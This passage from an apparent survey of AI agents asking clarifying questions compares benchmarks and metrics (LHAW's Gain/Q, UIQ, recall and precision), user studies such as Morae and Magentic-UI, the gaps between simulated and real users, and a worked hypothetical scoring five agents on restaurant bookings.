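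A question can also be unnecessary for the current task but useful later, and iPrefBench would count it as unnecessary. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seat preference that improves each flight booking by 0.05, where asking about it carries a penalty of 0.15. The question isn't worth asking for one booking, but it is for four, which gain 0.20 in total. In the paper's simulation, about a third of the preferences worth asking about were worthwhile only because the agent could reuse the answer over 20 tasks. A method that considered only the current task asked about 5.1% of these, while one that counted later uses asked about 80.3%. However, an agent that asked about every unknown preference did worse, after the penalty for its questions, than one that never asked.

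## LHAW: how much task success each question adds

iPrefBench decides in advance which questions are worth asking, and its judge doesn't consider what the agent did with the answer. A question can be on the right subject and still make no difference. An agent may ask for Kevin's address, receive it, and mistype it, or ask about a detail it would have got right anyway.

To find out whether questions help, researchers can run the same task with and without access to the user. AppWorld-UL came close by either withholding GPT-5.5's answers or giving them all at the start, but an agent that starts with the answers doesn't need to ask. LHAW, published by Pu and colleagues in February 2026, gives agents the same incomplete instruction in both conditions and adds an ask action in one of them. The agents use tools, write code and do office work, but the method would suit GUI agents too.

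### Removing details in controlled amounts

LHAW takes its tasks from three older benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using outside tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). A language model splits each instruction into segments, such as a file name or a time limit, and labels each one as goal, constraint, input or context. It then scores each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 on criticality (how badly the task would go with the wrong value) and on guessability (how easily the agent could recover the right one).

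- Priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of an output file that only the user knows scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The team uses these scores to help choose which one or two segments to delete.

Agents then attempt each shortened instruction several times without the user, and the team sorts the variants by the results. A variant is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, benign if every attempt succeeds and passes the same checkpoints (sub-goals), and divergent if at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts pass different checkpoints. After discarding variants that had become new tasks, the team selected 285, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

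With so few attempts, a variant can be labeled "outcome-critical" even though an agent might guess the missing detail. If an agent has a 30% chance of guessing it, three attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The label also depends on the agent. GPT-5.2 passed none of the 31 outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro without the user, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of them.

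### Gains from access to the user

Pu and colleagues ran each variant three times per condition and counted it as passed if at least one run succeeded. These are the results for the 100 variants from MCP-Atlas. The question counts for all models except Sonnet are calculated from the number of runs with a question and the average number of questions in those runs.

| Model | Passed without the user | Passed with the user | Gain in points | Questions in 300 runs | Gain/Q |
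|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 31 | 207 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 32 | 484 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 26 | 162 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 32 | 186 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 21 | 139 | 0.15 |

Most of the gain came from the outcome-critical variants, as expected if the answers caused it. Opus rose from 14% to 70% on those, from 73% to 77% on divergent variants, and from 90% to 100% on benign ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% on benign variants, a difference of only two tasks.

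Opus passed 100% of the original tasks, so it seems to have lost 22 points even when it could ask a user questions. Part of that gap exists because the team kept only tasks that Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each passed at least once. This guarantees Opus 100% if the score comes from the same runs. Sonnet wasn't used to select tasks, so its 87% on the original tasks is a fairer upper limit for its 71% with the user.

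A similar problem affects GPT-5.2's gain on SWE-Bench Pro. Without the user, the model passed all 69 divergent and benign variants and none of the 31 outcome-critical ones, as one would expect if the team had assigned the labels from those same runs. With the user, it passed 22 of the 31, but it might have passed some of those on a second try anyway. Repeating the runs without the user would show how many.

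### Gain per question

LHAW's measure of efficiency is Gain/Q:

- Gain/Q = percentage points gained with the user / total number of questions in all runs

Sonnet gained 32 points with 186 questions, so its Gain/Q is 0.17. With 100 variants, each point is one variant, so Sonnet used about six questions for each extra variant it passed. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but used about 15 questions per extra variant.

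The formula makes scores from different benchmarks hard to compare. If the team doubled the number of variants and the agents behaved the same way, the gain would still be 32 points but the number of questions would double, so Gain/Q would halve. More runs per variant would also lower it. Dividing the average gain per run by the average number of questions per run avoids this. With the user, the average share of each task's checkpoints that Sonnet passed rose by 23.3 percentage points, and Sonnet asked 0.62 questions per run, so it gained about 38 points per question. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 gained about 14 points per question.

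Either version can favour an agent that rarely asks. An agent that asked one question in the whole benchmark and passed one more variant would have a Gain/Q of 1, far above every model in the table. The highest published value is Gemini 3 Pro's 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, and the figures imply only about 20 questions and four extra variants passed. Another table in the paper gives Gemini's gain on MCP-Atlas as 31 points instead of 26, which would raise its Gain/Q there from 0.16 to 0.19 and put it ahead of Sonnet.

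Gain/Q is also an average, so it doesn't show whether more questions would be worth asking. Pu and colleagues varied how often Sonnet asked questions by changing what its prompt said about the user. The prompt described either a "supervisor" who was waiting to answer questions, a "standard" user who was working on something else but available, or an "executive" who was very busy and not to be disturbed over minor details.

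| Prompt | Questions | Gain in checkpoints passed | Gain/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |
| Original | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |

The first two prompts have the same Gain/Q, although the original one led to a much larger gain. It produced 62 more questions than the first prompt and added 6.6 points, or 0.11 per question. The standard prompt produced another 55 questions but added only 0.5 points, or less than 0.01 per question, and a difference that small could be chance. These increments are more useful than the averages for deciding how readily an agent should ask.

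*Asking What Matters* avoids the ratio by comparing two models with about the same success rate. Each model wrote questions for a software task and a separate agent did the work, so the models' own coding skill didn't affect the comparison. A model trained to ask questions matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% but asked 3.0 questions on average, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. When two models are equally successful, the one that asks fewer questions is better, however much each question bothers the user.

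### Flags for wasteful questions and ignored answers

A low Gain/Q doesn't show what was wrong with the questions. Pu and colleagues therefore had a language model read the runs that contained questions and flag faults. Three of its flags concern excessive questioning:

- Redundant: the agent repeats a question or asks for something the user has already said. This flag requires more than one question.
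- Unnecessary: the agent asks for information that is already in the instruction.
- Excessive cost: the agent asks at least three questions, and its "cost-efficiency" is below 0.3. The judge's prompt doesn't define cost-efficiency, but describes the fault as too many questions for the improvement achieved.

The paper reports these three together as over-clarification. The judge found it in 38% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked questions, compared with 22% for Sonnet, 15% for Opus, and 8% to 12% for the Gemini models. This fits GPT-5.2's low Gain/Q. The paper reports no comparison of the flags with human judgement, and it is hard to judge whether questions improved a single run enough without seeing how the run would have gone without them.

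Another flag, for compound questions, conflicts with Gain/Q, which appears to count messages and so rises when an agent combines questions.

The judge also flags agents that receive a correct answer and then ignore it, misapply it, or use only part of it. It found one of these faults in 7% to 15% of runs with questions. Among the runs that failed, the rate was 35% for Gemini 3 Pro and 41% for Gemini 3 Flash. The questions in those failed runs may have been good, but like pointless questions, they added nothing to Gain/Q.

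Li and colleagues looked at 1,230 cases in which a web agent did worse on a request in a user's own words than on the original request. In 59.9% of them, the agent acted on what the user said but got at least one requirement wrong. Only 17.1% were due solely to requirements the user had never mentioned. Better questions would probably have prevented few of these losses, which may be one reason forcing an agent to ask did not raise completion.

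### Asking compared with remembering on a phone

*MemU-Bench*, in which a forgetful user can give only rough clues, makes the comparison with and without the user on phones. It has 118 tasks with vague instructions, such as "Modify the group meeting time", and the missing details are somewhere in recordings of the user's earlier phone use, which run from 100 to 800 steps. The table compares four conditions for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B:

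| What the agent has | Success | Efficiency | Success weighted by efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction only | 13.6% | 0.72 | 9.7% |
| The instruction and a user who gives clues | 39.0% | 0.62 | 24.1% |
| A running summary of the recordings | 35.6% | 0.82 | 29.3% |
| AppMem, a memory sorted by app | 52.5% | 0.90 | 47.1% |

Efficiency is the number of steps a person needed divided by the number the agent took, capped at 1 and averaged over the tasks the agent passed. The last column averages the same ratio over all tasks, counting failures as zero.

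With clues, the agent passed about 30 more tasks. When the team repeated an evaluation of this model three times, success stayed within 1.7 points of the average, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Asking also led to slightly more successes than the summary, but the agent took more steps, so the summary did better in the last column. Efficiency may also have fallen partly because the tasks the agent had failed before required more searching.

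AppMem did best on every measure without the user having to answer anything. But the benchmark puts the answers in the recordings and gives the user a poor memory, so this result doesn't show that memory is generally better than asking. In iPrefBench, the ask-only facts aren't in any history. AppMem also failed to retrieve the necessary details on about a third of the tasks, and an agent that asked only in those cases might do better than either method alone. *MemU-Bench* doesn't report a test of that combination.

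The agent passed about 78% of the tasks for which AppMem had retrieved the right details. It failed the rest because it had trouble operating the phone.

### Clarification and second attempts on a desktop

An agent that fails a task may pass it on the next try with no new information. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The agent passed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so its result varied between runs on about 42% of them.

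This makes a single comparison unreliable. Suppose an agent passes a task 40% of the time without asking and 60% of the time with the answer. If researchers run it once each way, the run with the answer has a 36% chance of doing better, a 16% chance of doing worse, and a 48% chance of tying.

LHAW also changes the agent's prompt when it adds the ask action. It includes a note that mentions the action, warns that the task may be missing critical information, and says that an automatic grader will look for exact answers. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, but its average checkpoint score was 7 points higher in the condition with the user, so chance or the note must have caused the difference. A cleaner design would use the same prompt and ask action in both conditions, and have the user reply "I don't know" in one of them.

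Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues separated the effect of information from the effect of trying again. They ran each task three times with the original instruction and three times with a clarified version, which a language model had rewritten to state what the grading program would check. In two further conditions, the agent had the original instruction and could retry up to five times after a failure. In one, it received no explanation of the failure. In the other, a simulated user who knew the grading result told it how its work differed from what was wanted.

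| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
| Retries without explanation | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 62.3% / 49.6% |
| Retries with explanation | 73.0% / 63.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

The first figure in each cell is the share of runs that succeeded, and the second is the share of tasks that the agent passed in all three runs. Clarified instructions improved both for every model. The team compared results task by task to check whether the gains could be due to chance. The number of tasks passed in all three runs rose by a net 48 for GPT-5, 22 for Claude and nine for Kimi. Kimi's gain was small enough to be chance.

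Retrying with an explanation raised GPT-5's success by 15.4 points, but retrying without one raised it by 6.9. Across the three models, retrying alone accounted for 42% to 53% of the improvement. Anyone comparing only the first and last rows would attribute all of the improvement to the explanation.

None of these agents asked a question. The simulated user commented only after a failure and had information about what the grading program checked for, which real users don't have. The experiment shows that missing information makes agents less reliable, but not that they would have asked for it.

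### Estimated gains when no one answers

Huang and colleagues estimate the value of questions that nobody answered from the same agents' results on complete versions of the tasks. AM-Bench has 48 tasks, ranging from scheduling meetings to repairing software, which the team ran with five models and four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and context. Each task also has six versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint is unclear or missing. For each kind of gap, the estimate is:

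- Estimated gain = share of runs with a question × (average success of the same agents on the complete tasks − actual success of those runs)

The last column below is the estimated gain divided by the share of runs with a question.

| What is wrong with the instruction | Runs with a question | Actual success | Estimated success | Gain in points | Gain per run with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
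| Goal unclear | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% | 6.6 | 50 |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% | 24.1 | 76 |
| Context unclear | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 6.6 | 56 |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% | 9.6 | 62 |
| Constraint unclear | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% | 3.1 | 54 |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 | 65 |

Questions seem to help in every row, adding an estimated 50 points or more per run that contains one. The overall gain varies mainly because agents ask at different rates. When a constraint was missing, such as a ban on opening protected profiles, agents asked in only 4.9% of runs. The team estimates that those questions prevented 4.2% of the failures that complete information could have avoided. An agent that rarely asks can therefore have a high gain per question and still leave nearly all of these failures in place.

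The estimate can also reverse a ranking. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of runs, compared with 10.7% for Codex. NullClaw's actual success rate was lower than Codex's (19.9% against 22.2%), but its estimated rate was higher (36.0% against 29.6%).

These figures are probably too high. They are calculated as if one reply restores everything missing, and they leave out any harm done before the question. If an agent opens a protected profile and then asks whether it was allowed to, its replacement result may still count as a success.

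### Two missing facts

These comparisons all measure the combined effect of an agent's questions. Crediting each question separately is harder when a task needs more than one answer. In an example from Pu and colleagues, the user wants a spreadsheet with sky-blue header cells and centred text, but the shortened instruction omits both the colour and the alignment. If the agent can guess neither and passes only when both are right, its chance of passing is 0% with no answers or one answer, and 100% with both.

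The agent fails unless it learns both the colour and the alignment. If it asks about the colour first, that answer adds nothing and the answer about alignment adds 100 points. Asking in the other order reverses the credit, although the questions, the answers and the finished spreadsheet are the same.

Researchers could instead withhold one answer at a time. The agent fails if either answer is missing, so each question gets 100 points, for a total of 200 on a task worth 100. Averaging each question's gain over both orders of providing the answers gives each question 50 points. This average is called the Shapley value in game theory, and the shares always add up to the total gain.

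The shares are unequal if one fact is easier to guess. Suppose the agent centres the text half the time without asking. It then has a 50% chance of passing if it knows only the colour, but still 0% if it knows only the alignment.

| How to assign credit | Colour, neither guessable | Alignment, neither guessable | Colour, alignment guessable | Alignment, alignment guessable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
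| Colour first | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Alignment first | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Withhold one answer at a time | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Average over both orders | 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 |

Withholding one answer at a time has the opposite fault when two questions get the same information. If the agent asks for the colour's name and then for its code, it needs only one of the answers. Neither question would get credit, because withholding one answer would still leave the agent with the other.

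LHAW's results suggest that such combinations matter. On MCP-Atlas, access to the user added 13 points for Opus when one segment was missing and 42 when two were. The other four models also gained more with two segments missing, though the difference was slight for Sonnet. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user simply had more to tell the models. The data doesn't show how often an agent needed both answers, because the team didn't run a condition in which the user answered questions about only one of the two missing segments.

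### The cost of repetition

Testing two missing facts requires four conditions: no answers, each answer alone, and both answers. Four missing facts, about the average in HiL-Bench, require 16 conditions. If an agent passes 40% of the time without an answer and 60% with it, researchers need about 185 runs in each condition to measure the 20-point gain to within 10 points. Sixteen conditions would take almost 3,000 runs for one task.

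Measuring the average gain over a whole benchmark takes far fewer runs per task. With 185 tasks, one run per task in each condition gives about the same precision. This is enough to tell whether access to the user helps an agent, but not which questions helped.

On an emulated phone, researchers could save the device's state and the agent's history just before a question, then continue from there several times with the real answer and several times with "I don't know". All the runs would share the same earlier steps, so those steps could not cause differences between them. This would also take less computation, since only the steps after the question need repeating.

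## Morae: what a question costs and gives a real user

UIQ halves the score of an agent that sends a second message, HiL-Bench's reward subtracts 0.1 for an irrelevant question, and LHAW divides the gain in success by the number of questions. These penalties all represent the nuisance to the user. But questions don't interrupt or annoy a simulated user, so only studies with people can show whether the penalties are about the right size.

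### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking and doing nothing

The idea of weighing whether a question is worth asking is older than GUI agents. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule something. It then either filled in an appointment, asked whether they wanted one, or did nothing.

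Each option has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if they don't. The expected value is the average of the two, weighted by p, and LookOut picks the option with the highest. The values in this example are invented:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.7p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |

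LookOut should do nothing if p is below 0.29, ask if p is between 0.29 and 0.83, and act if p is above 0.83. If the user is busy and asking is worth 0.1 less in both columns, the range for asking shrinks to 0.43–0.67.

A GUI agent's user has already requested the task, so the agent usually has to choose between asking and acting on its best guess. If an answer always settles the matter, Horvitz's rule simplifies to:

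- Ask if (chance of error × harm of error) > cost of interruption

In the example of the two Kevins, the chance of error was 10%. If a misdirected email takes ten minutes to sort out, guessing wastes one minute on average, so a question that takes the user half a minute is worth asking. But if the user is concentrating on something else and the interruption sets them back two minutes, the agent should send the email without asking.

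Horvitz treated interruptions as more disruptive in some situations than in others. Users took longer to turn to their calendar after a long email than after a short one, so LookOut waited longer before making an offer. Users could also set their own thresholds for asking and acting. The benchmarks' penalties, by contrast, are the same for every user at every moment.

### Ten people and three agents

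*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a web agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when the user has a choice to make. If the user wants the cheapest sweetened sparkling water and several flavours share the lowest price, Morae describes them and offers a short form for choosing one. At each step, it checks whether several options fit the request or a detail is missing. If so, it pauses once it has enough information to present the choice.

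The team first had four blind and low-vision people use an ordinary agent, based on the open-source TaxyAI, for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks, but in 182 of them (38%) it had made a choice that the user had left open. Interviews indicated that participants had been unaware of the other options in 95% of these cases. Users who don't know they had a choice can't complain that the agent didn't ask, so satisfaction ratings alone may not show that an agent asks too little.

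In the main study, ten other blind and low-vision people used Morae, TaxyAI and OpenAI's Operator to do tasks on a shopping site, in a calendar and in a document editor. These are the averages:

| | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
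| Confidence in using it alone, out of 7 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, and they rated their control over choices at 6.7 out of 7. They also spent about 50% longer on tasks with Morae than with Operator, which Peng and colleagues attribute mainly to the choices Morae offered. If the times are averages over all nine tasks, including failures, participants spent about 212 seconds per completed task with Morae and 200 with Operator, so time rose nearly in proportion to the number of tasks completed.

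The pauses may not explain all of Morae's advantage over Operator. Morae also played a sound for each action, confirmed results and gave instructions for the user's own screen reader. Operator showed its work as a video stream, which a screen reader can't read. Running Morae with the pauses turned off would separate these effects. Pausing may also help sighted users less, since they can notice the other flavours themselves.

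### Were the pauses wanted?

Participants in the user study rated their satisfaction, awareness, control, ease of choosing and confidence, but the study did not measure unwanted pauses. One participant said they would be comfortable letting the agent continue alone and suggested a setting for how often it should pause.

The team counted wrong pauses in a separate test without participants. The test used 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. A pause counted as correct only at the exact step the researchers had marked.

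| | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of pauses | 58.7% | 59.7% |
| Recall of pauses | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Success when a pause was needed | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 55.5% | 44.8% |

By this standard, about four in ten of Morae's pauses were wrong. Some may have been only a step early, which the later rule in Navi-plus would have allowed. Morae also did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no pause, where any pause counted as a failure. Unnecessary pauses may not explain the whole gap, because Operator's model was specially trained to use interfaces, while Morae ran on the general-purpose GPT-4o.

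The user study drew its tasks from this test set, so participants probably encountered some needless pauses and still rated Morae highly. That is mildly encouraging, but each participant used it for only part of a two-hour session, and pauses that seem considerate at first may become tiresome after a month.

### Which interruptions people mind

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web agent that asks clarifying questions and requests approval for its plans and risky actions. Twelve people used it for three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. In interviews, five wanted more clarifying questions when a request was vague. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to add something to a shopping cart, and three found it excessive to approve a plan they had just changed.

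The complaints were mostly about confirmations, while several people wanted more questions about missing facts. A query count combines both kinds of question. Two participants also preferred several questions in one interruption to the same questions spread over time. This supports favoring combined messages, as UIQ does, over treating compound questions as a fault, as LHAW does, but two people are very little evidence. The participants were also an unusual group. All 12 worked for a large technology firm and were familiar with agents, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which appears to describe the same study.

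Confirmations can be worthwhile when an agent makes many mistakes. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Horvitz's approach to tasks with many steps. Its method schedules checks to minimise the user's expected time, including the time to find an error and wait for the agent to redo its work. In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent, sometimes with these checks and sometimes with a single check at the end.

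The scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. Most participants (81%) preferred them, and 77% disagreed that they disrupted the task. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when it made it midway, but tasks took 4.5% longer when the mistake came late. The agent made a mistake in six of each participant's seven trials, which favours checking. If the agent rarely made mistakes, most of these checks would waste the user's time, although the method would then schedule fewer of them.

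How an agent gets the user's attention also matters. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. A small window changed colour as the agent's errors accumulated, and the agent paused if it got stuck. People did better overall with this setup than with text updates, and their arithmetic did not suffer. The study tested alerts rather than questions, but an agent could signal a question in the same way and let the user answer when convenient.

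These studies measured time, preference and control more than burden. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) included a survey that asked about burden directly. After talking to a customer-service agent, people rated whether it had asked too few questions, too many or about the right number, and whether answering took low, medium or high effort. Their ratings were almost the same whether or not the agent had passed the benchmark's automatic test, so a success rate can't replace them.

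Having a language model fill in the survey doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent clearly higher than people did on how human it seemed and whether they would use it again.

### How simulated users differ from people

The strongest comparisons of simulated and real users come from τ-bench's customer-service conversations. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

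They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of these tasks. The team had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent never passed in five runs with a simulated user to those it always passed. The average success rate with the simulated user was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% with American participants. But the rates differed widely at some difficulty levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on the tasks it had never passed with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% on those it had passed 60% of the time.

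Part of the first difference is probably chance, since an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes passes. Chance is a weaker explanation for the second difference.

The agent also asked questions slightly more often with people than with simulated users, in 56.3% of its messages compared with 51.8%. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Success also varied between groups of people, which a benchmark with one simulated user can't show. It was 50.6% for American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

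Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulated users made the agent look better than people did. These models were more cooperative and gave more details at the start. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's.

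This is hard to correct with instructions. When the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which brought results closer to those of the groups the simulated user had represented worst.

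These findings may not fully carry over to GUI agents. A τ-bench customer starts the conversation and explains the problem, while the simulated user in a GUI benchmark usually speaks only when the agent asks something, so it has fewer chances to volunteer information. On the other hand, the people in both studies were paid to play a role, and someone interrupted during a real working day may be less patient.

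### One agent, four users

A user's habits can change a question score even if the agent's policy stays the same. For example, suppose an agent has to make a restaurant reservation but doesn't know the time or the party size. It asks for each in a separate message, repeats a question if the answer is unclear, and skips a question if it already has the answer. If it can't get an answer, it guesses, in this case wrongly. The table gives its UIQ score for this task, along with its recall and precision as iPrefBench calculates them.

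| How the user replies | Messages | Facts learned | UIQ score | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly what the agent asks | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Gives the time and party size in the first reply | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| Is vague at first ("in the evening", "the usual crowd") | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| Gives the time, then says "just book it" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/2 | 2/2 |

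The user who volunteers information doubles the UIQ score but halves recall, because iPrefBench counts only the facts the agent asks about rather than all the facts it learns. The vague user lowers precision, even though the agent had good reason to repeat its questions. With the impatient user, recall and precision are perfect but the booking is wrong.

Some of these effects cancel out when comparing agents that all face the same simulated user. But a simulated user who volunteers everything especially helps agents that ask vague questions, making them look as capable as agents that ask specifically for the time and party size.

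Patience also affects whether an agent should combine its questions. If a person has a 90% chance of answering each message, an agent that asks for three facts separately gets all three about 73% of the time. If it asks for them in one message, it gets all three 90% of the time, assuming that a person who replies answers every part. With a simulated user that always replies in full, the agent gets all three facts either way.

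## The same five agents scored by each metric

Published scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly, because each benchmark has its own tasks, models and simulated user. Applying every formula to the same behaviour removes those differences. The test below is hypothetical and small enough to check by hand.

### Ten tasks and five agents

Four of the ten tasks are restaurant bookings that leave out the time and the party size, so eight facts are missing in total. The other six tasks have complete instructions, and every agent passes all six. Without a user, every agent would also pass one of the four bookings, because the app's default time and party size happen to be right.

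- Agent A never asks. It passes only the lucky booking.
- Agent B sends three messages on every task, each with one request. On a booking, it asks for the time, the party size, and whether to tap Confirm. On a complete task, it asks for three things the instruction already states. It passes all four bookings.
- Agent C asks for the time in one message and the party size in another. It passes all four bookings.
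- Agent D asks for both in one message and passes all four bookings.
- Agent E asks exactly as C does, but then fails three of the four bookings, for instance by picking the wrong date.

C, D and E ask nothing on the six complete tasks. The user answers every request in full.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on the four bookings | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Messages on the six complete tasks | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
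| Information requests | 0 | 30 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Missing facts obtained, out of 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bookings passed, out of 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

### The arithmetic

In the next table, the query count and UIQ follow Kong and colleagues, recall and precision follow Ning and colleagues, and the required-question rule follows Chen and colleagues' AppWorld-UL. The last row is modelled on Gain/Q from Pu and colleagues, but it counts tasks instead of percentage points. It takes the number of bookings each agent passed, subtracts the one it would have passed without a user, and divides the result by all the agent's messages.

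| Metric | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per interaction task | 0/4 = 0 | 12/4 = 3 | 8/4 = 2 | 4/4 = 1 | 8/4 = 2 |
| UIQ | 0/4 = 0 | (4 × 1/3)/10 = 0.13 | (4 × 1/2)/4 = 0.50 | (4 × 1)/4 = 1.00 | (1 × 1/2)/4 = 0.125 |
| Recall | 0/8 = 0 | 8/8 = 1 | 8/8 = 1 | 8/8 = 1 | 8/8 = 1 |
| Precision per information request | 0/0, undefined | 8/30 = 0.27 | 8/8 = 1 | 8/8 = 1 | 8/8 = 1 |
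| Bookings passed under the required-question rule | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Extra successes per message | 0/0, undefined | (4 − 1)/30 = 0.10 | (4 − 1)/8 = 0.375 | (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 | (1 − 1)/8 = 0 |

B's UIQ is low because its three messages per booking cut each success to a third of a point, and its questions on the six complete tasks raise the denominator from four to ten. The query count covers only B's 12 messages on the bookings, so B would still average three queries if it had asked nothing on the complete tasks.

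A's lucky booking earns no credit under UIQ or the required-question rule, but it counts towards the plain success rate. By that measure, A passes seven of the ten tasks without ever asking a question, the same number as E, which asks only good ones.

### UIQ puts perfect questions level with a flood of them

E asks for every missing fact once and makes no unnecessary requests, while B makes 22. Yet their UIQ scores are almost equal, at 0.125 and 0.13, because UIQ penalises the mistakes E makes after getting answers about as heavily as B's unnecessary requests. Without those mistakes, E would score 0.50, the same as C, while asking the same questions as before.

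Even the order of B and E depends on how many complete tasks the test includes. Each complete task on which B asks something lowers its UIQ, while E's stays the same. With seven complete tasks instead of six, B would score 1.33/11, or 0.121, and fall behind E. With none, it would score 0.33 and be far ahead. MobileWorld has about three and a half other tasks for each interaction task. At that ratio, a test with four bookings would have about 14 complete tasks, and B's UIQ would be 0.07.

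### Recall and precision each miss a different fault

Recall is 1 for B, C, D and E, so it doesn't distinguish B from D, although B sends 30 messages and D sends four. The required-question rule doesn't distinguish them either, since it gives B, C and D four bookings each. It does separate E from B, C and D, because it also requires the right result.

Precision is low for B but the same for C, D and E. C and E score the same because precision doesn't measure what happens after the answer. C and D score the same because two requests count as two whether they arrive together or separately. A developer who saw a recall and precision of 1 for E would rightly conclude that its questions needed no work, but wouldn't know that three-quarters of its bookings were wrong.

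Rules for invalid questions would also penalize B. *AmbiBench* would classify B's question about tapping Confirm as a trivial confirmation and B's questions on complete tasks as repetitive. B's compliance is two-thirds on each booking and zero on each complete task, for an average of 0.27.

The other agents' compliance depends on how the benchmark treats a task with no questions:

| Treatment of a silent task | A | B | C, D and E |
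|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Zero compliance | 0 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Left out of the average | Undefined | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The first treatment gives A and D the same rank, and the second lowers the scores of C, D and E by 0.60 for correctly not asking. Only B's score is the same in all three rows, because B asks on every task.

### Is D better than C?

Agents C and D obtain the same facts and pass the same tasks. D scores twice as high as C on UIQ and extra successes per message, but their recall and precision are equal. In AppWorld-UL, one message can match several stored questions, so D's combined message fully meets the required-question rule.

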